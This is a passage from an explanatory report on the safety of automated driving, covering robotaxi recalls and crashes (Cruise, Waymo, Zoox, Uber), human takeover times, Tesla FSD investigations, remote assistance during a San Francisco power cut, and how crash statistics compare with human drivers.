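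There is no public evidence of a fault in perception, planning or maps, and the car was on an ordinary street in its service area. If the investigators find fault with the car's approach speed, the issue will be how the system weighs delay against the chance that a hidden child runs out. News reports from November 2026 mention no conclusion from NHTSA or the NTSB.

### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

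The most serious case involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct what followed and published the firm's report in January 2024.

The Cruise car braked but hit the woman, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Depending on the kind of collision it had registered, the software would then either keep the car where it was or pull it over so that it would not block traffic.

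The software was no longer tracking the woman's position accurately, and it classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. One of the side cameras could see her feet and lower legs, and the system briefly detected them, but it did not classify them as part of a person or keep tracking them. It therefore responded as it would to a side collision and began to pull over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped when the system detected abnormal motion in a wheel, without having identified a person under the car. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

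The evidence suggests that the dragging resulted from a perception error and a rule that relied too heavily on perception. Pulling over is usually a better minimal risk condition than stopping in a live lane, but it can be far worse after a collision with a pedestrian. A rule that required the car to stay put unless it could account for everyone nearby would have prevented the dragging, even with the same misclassification. Exponent's findings do not implicate RL, and the decision to pull over looks more like the result of a programmed rule than of a policy learned from rewards.

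Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after a collision of this kind. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the new software never ran for long in driverless service.

### Earlier recalls and other operators

Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix, as The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) reported. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The towing was unusual, so this is one of the clearer candidates for distribution shift, but Waymo did not publish the training data needed to check.

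Waymo issued a second recall in June 2024, after one of its empty cars hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. The software had assigned the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do, and the map lacked a hard edge between the roadway and the pole. Waymo corrected both problems. In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 vehicles over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts the June 2026 recall as the company's sixth, which makes the two in November the seventh and eighth.

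Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also recalled its software after a wrong prediction. In April 2025, the software in an empty Zoox vehicle in Las Vegas predicted that a car approaching the road from the side would keep moving. The car stopped, and the Zoox vehicle could not avoid hitting it. The following month, a person on an electric scooter collided with a Zoox vehicle in San Francisco and fell beside it. The vehicle then started moving again and completed its turn. It did not touch the rider again, but the danger resembled that in the Cruise case. Zoox changed the software to keep its vehicles still in such situations.

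Less public evidence is available from China. In August 2025 a robotaxi run by Baidu's Apollo Go service fell into a construction pit in Chongqing while carrying a passenger, who was unhurt. It is unclear from news reports whether the car failed to detect the pit, misjudged it or followed an outdated map.

The table compares the main cases. "Inside" means that the company was sending cars into such places and, as far as public records show, had not excluded the condition. The companies' recall reports do not include their complete operational design domains (ODDs).

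| Condition | Declared domain | What the car did | Remedy | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus (Waymo) | Inside | Stopped or slowed, then drove past | Staying still takes priority over clearing the way | Most incidents NHTSA identified came after the update; Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
| Flooded fast road (Waymo) | Inside until 20 April 2026, then partly excluded | Detected the water, slowed and continued | Weather and map restrictions | Cars entered flooded streets in May |
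| Closed freeway lanes (Waymo) | Freeways inside; status of closed lanes not public | Passed closure signs or drove between cones | Mitigations in April, software in June, narrower scope on 6 November, then no driverless freeway trips | After each of the first three |
| Officer hidden by traffic (Waymo) | Inside | Stopped, then drove on without a signal | Software update completed on 6 November 2026 | None reported |
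| Child emerging between vehicles (Waymo) | Inside | Braked and hit the child | None announced; investigations open | Not applicable |
| Pedestrian under the car (Cruise) | Inside | Stopped, then pulled over | Car remains stationary | No long trial; service ended |

### When the car detects the hazard and still chooses wrongly

A neural network's unfamiliarity with a scene explains only some of these failures. The car in the flood had detected the water, and many of the cars that passed school buses had first stopped or slowed for them. The car at the junction had recognised the officer's signal, and the one in the Phoenix alley had registered the pole it hit. An alarm for unfamiliar scenes might not have gone off in any of these four cases, and even if it had, the car would still have needed a correct rule for what to do next.

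These cases are therefore closer to specification failure, but a wrong priority can enter a driving system in several ways. An engineer may have written it as a rule or set a number too low. RL may have produced it if the reward gave too much credit for keeping traffic moving. Imitation learning could also have produced it, because people drive slowly through standing water too, and five other vehicles passed the same school bus in Austin in January 2026. Waymo uses both kinds of learning, but its recall reports do not link any of these errors to either.

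Detection is also a matter of degree. A system may estimate a 20 per cent probability of deep water and continue because that is below its threshold for stopping. It would be accurate to report that the car "detected" water, but better perception might have raised the estimate and stopped the car. Waymo's report does not give the estimate, so the evidence that its planner was at fault is strong but incomplete.

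### Why remedies did not hold

A remedy usually targets the cause that engineers found, so the outcome the public cares about can still occur for other reasons. Waymo corrected the rule that made cars move out of a school bus's way, but a car could still pass a bus because of a remote assistant's mistake. Similarly, information about planned closures can help at a freeway ramp in Phoenix, but not with a rolling police roadblock that forms within minutes.

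The school-bus fault began when an update introduced predictions that interacted badly with an older rule. Each fix is also an update and carries the same kind of risk, so a developer has to retest both the behaviour it wants to fix and the behaviour that already worked.

Failures also cluster because the cars in a fleet share their software. The 13 freeway entries before the June recall fell on three dates, with five in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and one on a third. If a company notices the first entry in time, it could divert the rest of the fleet.

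Clusters make it harder to tell whether a remedy has worked, since seven entries at one closure provide little more information than one. If dangerous closures arise independently at an average rate of λ per month, the chance of seeing none in t months is e^(−λt). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one a month, a company needs about three months without an incident, because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05. To show that it is below one a year, the company needs about three years, or a proportionally larger fleet that meets more closures. The press accounts of Waymo's November recall list no entries between late June, when freeway driving resumed, and 1 October, a little over three months later. For part of that time, the cars were back on only some of their freeways.

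## Is a human a reliable fallback?

A human can rescue an automated vehicle only if the warning leaves enough time to understand the problem and act. In a car with driver assistance, the driver must watch the road throughout and may get no warning at all. With a Level 3 system, the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so in uncertain situations it sends a request for advice to a remote worker, often while stopped. Drivers tend to lose concentration when a system drives well, and remote workers cannot help in the last seconds before a collision.

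### How long a takeover takes

A takeover begins when the system sounds an alert or the driver notices something wrong. The driver then has to look up, find the hazard, choose a response, and steer or brake. Researchers usually measure the takeover time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. If a car travels at speed v, the takeover takes T seconds and the brakes then slow the car at a rate a, the car needs a distance of

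vT + v²/(2a)

to stop. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeovers and found an average time of about 2.7 seconds, though the averages in individual experiments ran from 0.7 to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and they responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual alert alone. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was urgent. The median was 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers busy with another task.

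The table gives the distances at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), assuming braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road.

| Takeover | Time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance to a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in Zhang and colleagues | 2.7 s | 81 m | 145 m |
| Median, nothing urgent, no other task | 4.6 s | 138 m | 202 m |
| Median, nothing urgent, another task | 6.1 s | 183 m | 247 m |
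| Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton | 25.7 s | 771 m | 835 m |

People act faster in an emergency, so the lower rows overstate the delay when a crash is close. But Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers with 5 seconds' warning, who reacted sooner than drivers with 7, generally made worse decisions. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A car at motorway speed travels more than a kilometre in that time.

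Suppose fog cuts visibility to 100 metres and a stationary car appears at that distance. Braking alone takes 64 metres, which leaves 36 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the takeover. Few drivers could take over that quickly after a period of inattention. The alert therefore has to come when visibility drops, before any obstacle is visible.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

Drivers of a reliable system get little practice at catching its mistakes. Norman Mackworth described the underlying problem in 1948, in experiments prompted by wartime radar work. People watching for rare signals missed more of them after the first half hour. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT found something similar when they followed 20 drivers for a month. By the end, drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and holds the car's speed, were more than twice as likely to show signs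 of disengagement as at the start. The sample was small, but the drivers used the system on their own trips.

A driver who is watching the road may still fail to intervene. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a nearly faultless system on a test track, then blocked the lane with a parked car or a large bag, which the system would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. They had been told about the system's limits, and many had also been reminded to watch the road. The drivers who crashed apparently saw the object but expected the car to avoid it.

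Test operators can lose attention too. An Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's 2019 accident report, the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept switching its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". After each switch it did not use her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

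The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 23 metres from Herzberg and travelling at about 43 miles per hour. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms could cause needless hard braking, and to give the operator time to take over. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a tenth of an average takeover time. The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to roughly 15 miles per hour.

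The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safeguards against complacency among the contributing factors. The company had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one. Uber's design relied on the operator when the software would not brake hard, but gave the operator almost no warning. The errors described in the report concern classification, prediction and a programmed delay, and nothing in it implicates RL.

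### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

Tesla's FSD uses only cameras to monitor the road ahead. When Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection" system that is meant to recognise when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. The safety regulator NHTSA began examining this detector in October 2024, after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which can precede a recall demand. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of vehicles with the system at 3,203,754.

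The regulator had identified nine crashes by then, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The regulator also described crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An attentive driver might still have seen that vehicle, since human eyes and cameras cope differently with glare, but a driver who relied on the alert would have had no time to react.

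Tesla started work on a revised detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's analysis found that the revision might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In those three, an earlier alert would have helped only if the driver responded in time. In March NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the revision or which cars had received it. Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher. The engineering analysis will cover six more recent incidents.

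NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Given the finding that people respond faster to sounds, removing the chime could have slowed takeovers. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that often sounds for nothing. That depends on how often the detector is wrong, and NHTSA has asked for counts of its false and missed alarms and for the threshold at which it triggers. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false ones.

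The letter also quotes Tesla's public statements that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and is not limited to specific conditions, and asks whether they are accurate. Drivers need to know where the system's ODD ends. If Tesla gives no visibility limit, a driver in thickening fog has no rule for when to take over and must rely on their own judgement or on the detector under investigation.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an article on a crash of 13 October, lists the upgrade to an engineering analysis but no outcome. The filings do not describe how Tesla trained the versions of FSD in these crashes. At least the fatal crash of November 2023 came well before the upgraded RL stage that Tesla announced in 2026.

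### Red lights and wrong lanes

Fog gives a driver a reason to pay more attention, but NHTSA opened another investigation on 7 October 2025 into traffic violations that can happen in clear weather. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. In the most common reports, FSD entered a junction against a red light or moved into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since addressed the problem.

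Some of the cars had stopped properly at the red light and then set off, which a waiting driver has little reason to expect. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the driver takes 2.7 seconds to brake, it moves 7.3 metres in that time, which at many junctions puts it in the path of crossing traffic. A change into an oncoming lane can leave even less time. If both vehicles travel at 15 metres per second, the gap between them closes at 30 metres per second and shrinks by 81 metres during an average takeover.

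The investigation therefore examines whether such manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". Complaints had risen to 62 by that December, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which also cites 14 crash reports and four media reports. The regulator asked Tesla to judge, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. It also requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the planned path, the alerts and the driver's actions. Such timelines could show whether a driver was inattentive or was paying attention but had no chance to intervene.

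Tesla found the request burdensome. In January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA (2026) extended some of the deadlines to 23 February. Digital Trends' list of events in October 2026 includes no outcome for this case either.

### Tesla's case for supervision

Tesla argues that no one should judge FSD by its manoeuvres alone. Its *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for its application to European regulators, describes FSD as a Level 2 system whose driver remains fully responsible for watching the road and intervening. As part of the safety design, a cabin camera and a steering-wheel force sensor check whether the driver is engaged, and the system issues escalating warnings if not. After prolonged inattention, it alerts the driver to take over immediately, then slows the car to a stop if the driver does not.

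This argument is coherent, because a supervised system can make errors and still be safe if the driver catches enough of them. If the system makes f dangerous errors per mile and the driver fails to correct a share m of them, uncorrected errors occur at a rate of f × m per mile. Suppose the system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver misses one in 50. An uncorrected error then occurs every 500,000 miles. If an update cuts dangerous errors to a tenth but the driver, now more relaxed, misses one in five, the rate of uncorrected errors stays the same. An update makes the combination safer only if the share of errors the driver misses grows by a smaller factor than the system's error rate shrinks.

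As evidence that attention remains high, Tesla reports that drivers had received a monitoring warning in the previous seven seconds in only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes by FSD in North America, or about 13 million. The figure counts only warnings, so it leaves out inattention that the camera missed. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, camera-based monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Even a perfect eye tracker would have classed the 21 drivers who hit the object on the test track as attentive.

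In the October crash, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. They had not confirmed that FSD was active, but the car's logs could show whether it was. If his account is right, the system missed both the closure and the sleeping driver, which shows how much a human fallback depends on driver monitoring.

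As Tesla says, the law and SAE's levels assign responsibility to the driver, but that does not make the driver take over any faster. The research supports driver monitoring as a partial safeguard. It works best when a driver looks away for a long time and is least effective when the driver is watching the road but trusts the car.

### What remote workers can do

Companies with driverless cars employ remote staff to advise the cars. Waymo's staff answer queries from a car, such as whether a school bus has its signals on, while the automated driving system keeps control. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the cars can reject a suggestion and that Waymo told Senator Ed Markey nobody drives its cars remotely. Some US staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to get it out of a traffic lane, but as of February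 they had done so only in training.

This arrangement avoids some of the risks of remote driving. Because remote staff do not steer the car, a lost connection or a delayed image need not make it swerve. But staff usually become involved only after the car detects that it needs help, so a car that confidently misjudges a flooded lane will not request it.

Remote workers can also give bad advice, and a car cannot reliably check an answer to a question its own system could not resolve. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but his office points to an NTSB investigation that casts doubt on this. In the Austin school-bus case of January 2026, the Waymo car acted on a remote worker's wrong answer.

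### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm their choice before they went ahead. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

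The local outlet The Voice of San Francisco counted almost 1,600 stoppages, many of them at junctions or in the way of emergency services. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told state regulators stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The county transport authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and acknowledged that its hotline for first responders had also been slow to answer. City officials and the company agreed that they had relied too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars.

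A team that is large enough on an ordinary day can be far too small when every car has the same problem. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of remote workers on duty worldwide at about 70, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose each car needs help once every five hours and each request takes two minutes. On average only 20 workers are busy. Now suppose a power cut makes 800 cars in one city ask for help after every ten minutes of driving. Even if all 70 workers serve that city, they can answer only 35 requests a minute. If W is the time in minutes from a request to the end of the answer, each car makes one request every 10 + W minutes, so

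800 / (10 + W) = 35

and W is about 13. The cars would spend more than half their time waiting. Waymo's real request rates may be very different, but the calculation shows why staffing for average demand fails when requests have a common cause.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, raised several possible causes, including lost communications, cars that rejected the advice they received, and an overloaded queue. Waymo's account supports the last of these. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which workers answered requests could matter as much as the number of workers.

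Smith also questioned whether a car that waits for help in a live lane meets the definition of Level 4. He argued that Level 3 may be more accurate if the car pauses where a human driver would not. On that view, the remote worker had become part of the fallback that the car was supposed to provide by itself.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, instructed cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its main remedy is to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Fewer checks shorten the queues and leave fewer streets blocked, but they also give remote workers fewer chances to correct a car before it moves. Waymo does not say how often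 a remote worker's answer changed what a car was about to do, so the size of that loss cannot be estimated from its account.

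## Do crash statistics show that automated driving is safe enough?

Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The evidence is strong, and some of it comes from researchers outside the company. The cars haven't driven enough miles to establish whether they also have a lower rate of deaths, and the comparison leaves out freeways and snow. Tesla's evidence is weaker, because a human supervises its system and drivers choose when to switch it on. Crash rates also depend on more than the learned policy, including, in Waymo's case, its maps, its remote staff and its decisions to keep cars away from flooded roads, so they don't measure what RL contributed.

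### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
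|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

(The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming that crashes occur independently and that the human rate is exactly right.)

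The reduction in injury crashes has been stable. Waymo's researchers found a reduction of 80 per cent in a peer-reviewed paper on the first 7.1 million miles. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo, found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at junctions, the same reduction as in the latest figures.

Results for the newest miles look similar. Subtracting an earlier edition of Waymo's statistics, which ends in December 2025, leaves about 100 million miles. In those miles Waymo's cars had about 61 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 357, a reduction of 83 per cent. They had no recorded serious-injury crashes, against about 20 expected for human drivers. The serious-injury count may rise, because Waymo classes a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

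### How Waymo calculates the human rate

Waymo takes crashes involving human drivers from state police records and includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, without freeways. It then divides the number of crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, by the miles people drove. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is equally safe, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

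Dense districts have more crashes, so Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. It cannot do the same for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

People also fail to report many crashes. Police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82, and the number avoided would fall from 841 to about 513. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. But the conclusion does not depend on the correction, because Waymo does not apply it to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, where the reductions are at least as large.

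Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they contain nobody to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from all operators for 2021 to 2024 and found that 52 per cent of the driverless cars in the more severe crashes were empty. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of these driverless-car crashes, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its statistics include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag result is a good answer, because it shows the same 82 per cent reduction and doesn't depend on who was in the car.

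### Independent checks and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers read the operators' descriptions of their crashes and kept those that a person would normally report to the police. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, compared with 900,509 in about 222 billion human-driven miles. The driverless rate is 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76 per cent.

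Deciding which incidents a person would report requires judgement. The IIHS team classed about 22 per cent of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, while a language model applying Jang's written criteria classed 27 per cent that way. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would shrink to about 61 per cent.

The results for individual cities are less settled. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco, where Waymo finds its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90 per cent. The two studies cover different periods and outcomes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low IIHS figure. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes, the human crash rate there will appear lower than it is. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was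 4 per cent higher than the human rate, but this was based on only 555,000 miles, a distance that would produce about two crashes at the human average for the four cities. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

Jang avoids the problem of mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. The mix of crash types does not measure how often cars crash, but it is consistent with the reductions that Waymo and IIHS found.

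Streetsblog USA also objects, in its headline, that human drivers set a bar that is "way too low". The average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Waymo answers that the average is the right baseline for measuring its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent fewer than for recent models with better safety equipment. However, Waymo had only two injury claims over the 25.3 million miles studied, and the comparison with recent models does not exclude drunk drivers. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an insurers' association, is asking for credible figures on the frequency, severity, causes and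 repair costs of claims.

Beating the average driver is also a different standard from being safe enough. Waymo itself makes this distinction and uses crash statistics to check, after the fact, the decisions made in its safety reviews.

### Tesla's case for European approval

In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla compares the rate of major collisions with FSD engaged to the rate in Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. The FSD rate is 31% of the manual rate on arterial roads, 50% on urban collector roads and 60% on local streets. Tesla cites more than 700 million miles of FSD driving on such roads in 2025, so chance is not the main concern.

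Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes differences between makes of car. But Tesla states that it does not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that its results are not causal estimates. Suppose collisions are five times as frequent on difficult miles as on easy ones, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 10 per cent of FSD's miles are difficult and 40 per cent of manual miles are, the average rates are

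FSD: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4
Manual: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6

The ratio is 0.54 even though FSD is no safer in either condition. Tesla reduces this problem by separating its data by road class, but the same local street can be easy to drive at noon and difficult on a wet night.

Tesla partly addresses the missing controls by repeating tests on fixed routes in six European cities and recording the weather and time of day. FSD passed 98.9 per cent of 6,974 roundabout tests, and Tesla classed none of the roughly 77 failures as safety-critical. Both the tests and the collision rates measure FSD together with a supervising human. They may support approving FSD as driver assistance, but they do not show how it would perform unsupervised.

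### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. If deaths occur independently, then after n miles without one we can be 95 per cent confident that a fleet's death rate per mile is below 3/n, as in the earlier calculation for freeway closures. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to automated driving in 2016. Using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. This would take 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, or about 16 months at Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require 214 to 272 million miles.

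Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the target, but they include deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another driver then hit and killed him. Other drivers appear to have caused both deaths, but the human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison includes them. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million. The 95 per cent upper bound on that rate is about 2.3, twice the human figure. Any further deaths would raise both the rate and its upper bound.

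Even this comparison is rough, because the national rate includes fast rural roads, where Waymo does not operate. The national rate also counts each death once, however many vehicles are involved, whereas Waymo's tally includes every fatal crash that involves one of its cars. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it publishes no separate figure for deaths. Researchers would need data on about 96 deaths to estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent, since the relative margin of error for N deaths is 1.96/√N. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number of deaths.

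The low number of serious injuries makes a low death rate likely, because deaths and serious injuries both usually result from violent collisions. This inference would fail if the cars killed people in some unusual way that rarely caused nonfatal injuries.

In Tesla's European road tests, engineering drivers covered 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3.8 such collisions per million miles, close to the 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million that IIHS found for US drivers. The definitions and countries differ, but a test of this length cannot establish much about rare events, even if none occur.

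### How a good average hides a repeated failure

Waymo's overall crash rate could hide a rare hazard, as a good average hid the danger of black ice in the earlier example. Suppose its cars meet some hazard on one mile in 100,000, or about 2,700 miles of their total. If they had injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate, that would add one crash. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 82 per cent.

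Many of Waymo's documented failures do not count toward the average crash rate. The company reported no collisions when its cars passed stopped school buses or drove into closed freeway lanes, and the comparison also excludes freeways. For these hazards, the useful statistic is the proportion of encounters in which the car did the wrong thing. Passing 5 of 1,000 stopped school buses would be a clear warning even if no child was crossing at the time.

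### One policy in thousands of cars

Suppose 1,000 human drivers meet the same dangerous condition, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of crashing. About ten will crash, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 robotaxis share a policy that has a 1 per cent chance of misreading the condition, in which case they all crash. The expected number of crashes is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

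Real fleets fall between these extremes. Robotaxis running the same policy may not all fail at the same hazard, because they approach it from different directions. Human drivers' crashes are not fully independent, as pile-ups in fog show. But people differ in eyesight, caution and experience, while robotaxis running the same policy share its weaknesses.

The intervals for Waymo's crash rates assume that crashes are independent. This is plausible for ordinary collisions at separate junctions, but much less so when cars sharing one policy drive through the same storm. A million safe miles during one storm provide little more information than a single test, as with several cars entering the same freeway closure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one storm in 100 causes a fleet-wide failure, a company would need about 300 storms without such a failure. After a failure, however,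 one successful update to the shared policy corrects every car.

### New software, new cities and new roads

Waymo combines the miles of all its software releases, because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. If its miles were spread evenly over 20 releases and only the current release's 13.6 million counted, the upper bound would be 22 deaths per 100 million miles, even if no one had died. Miles from older releases should count only in part. Much of the software usually carries over, but an update can introduce a new fault, as Waymo's did with school buses in August 2025.

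Insurers face a similar problem when they set a price for a city with little data. In simplified form, their estimate is

Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average of all cities)

where Z, the credibility weight, rises from 0 towards 1 as the city accumulates data. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied an extended version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. The weights were between 0.12 and 0.46, so even the best-documented city's estimate relied mostly on the others. A new city starts at zero. Jang's model can also borrow more from cities with similar streets, but Jang calculates that it would take about twelve cities to detect whether this improves the predictions.

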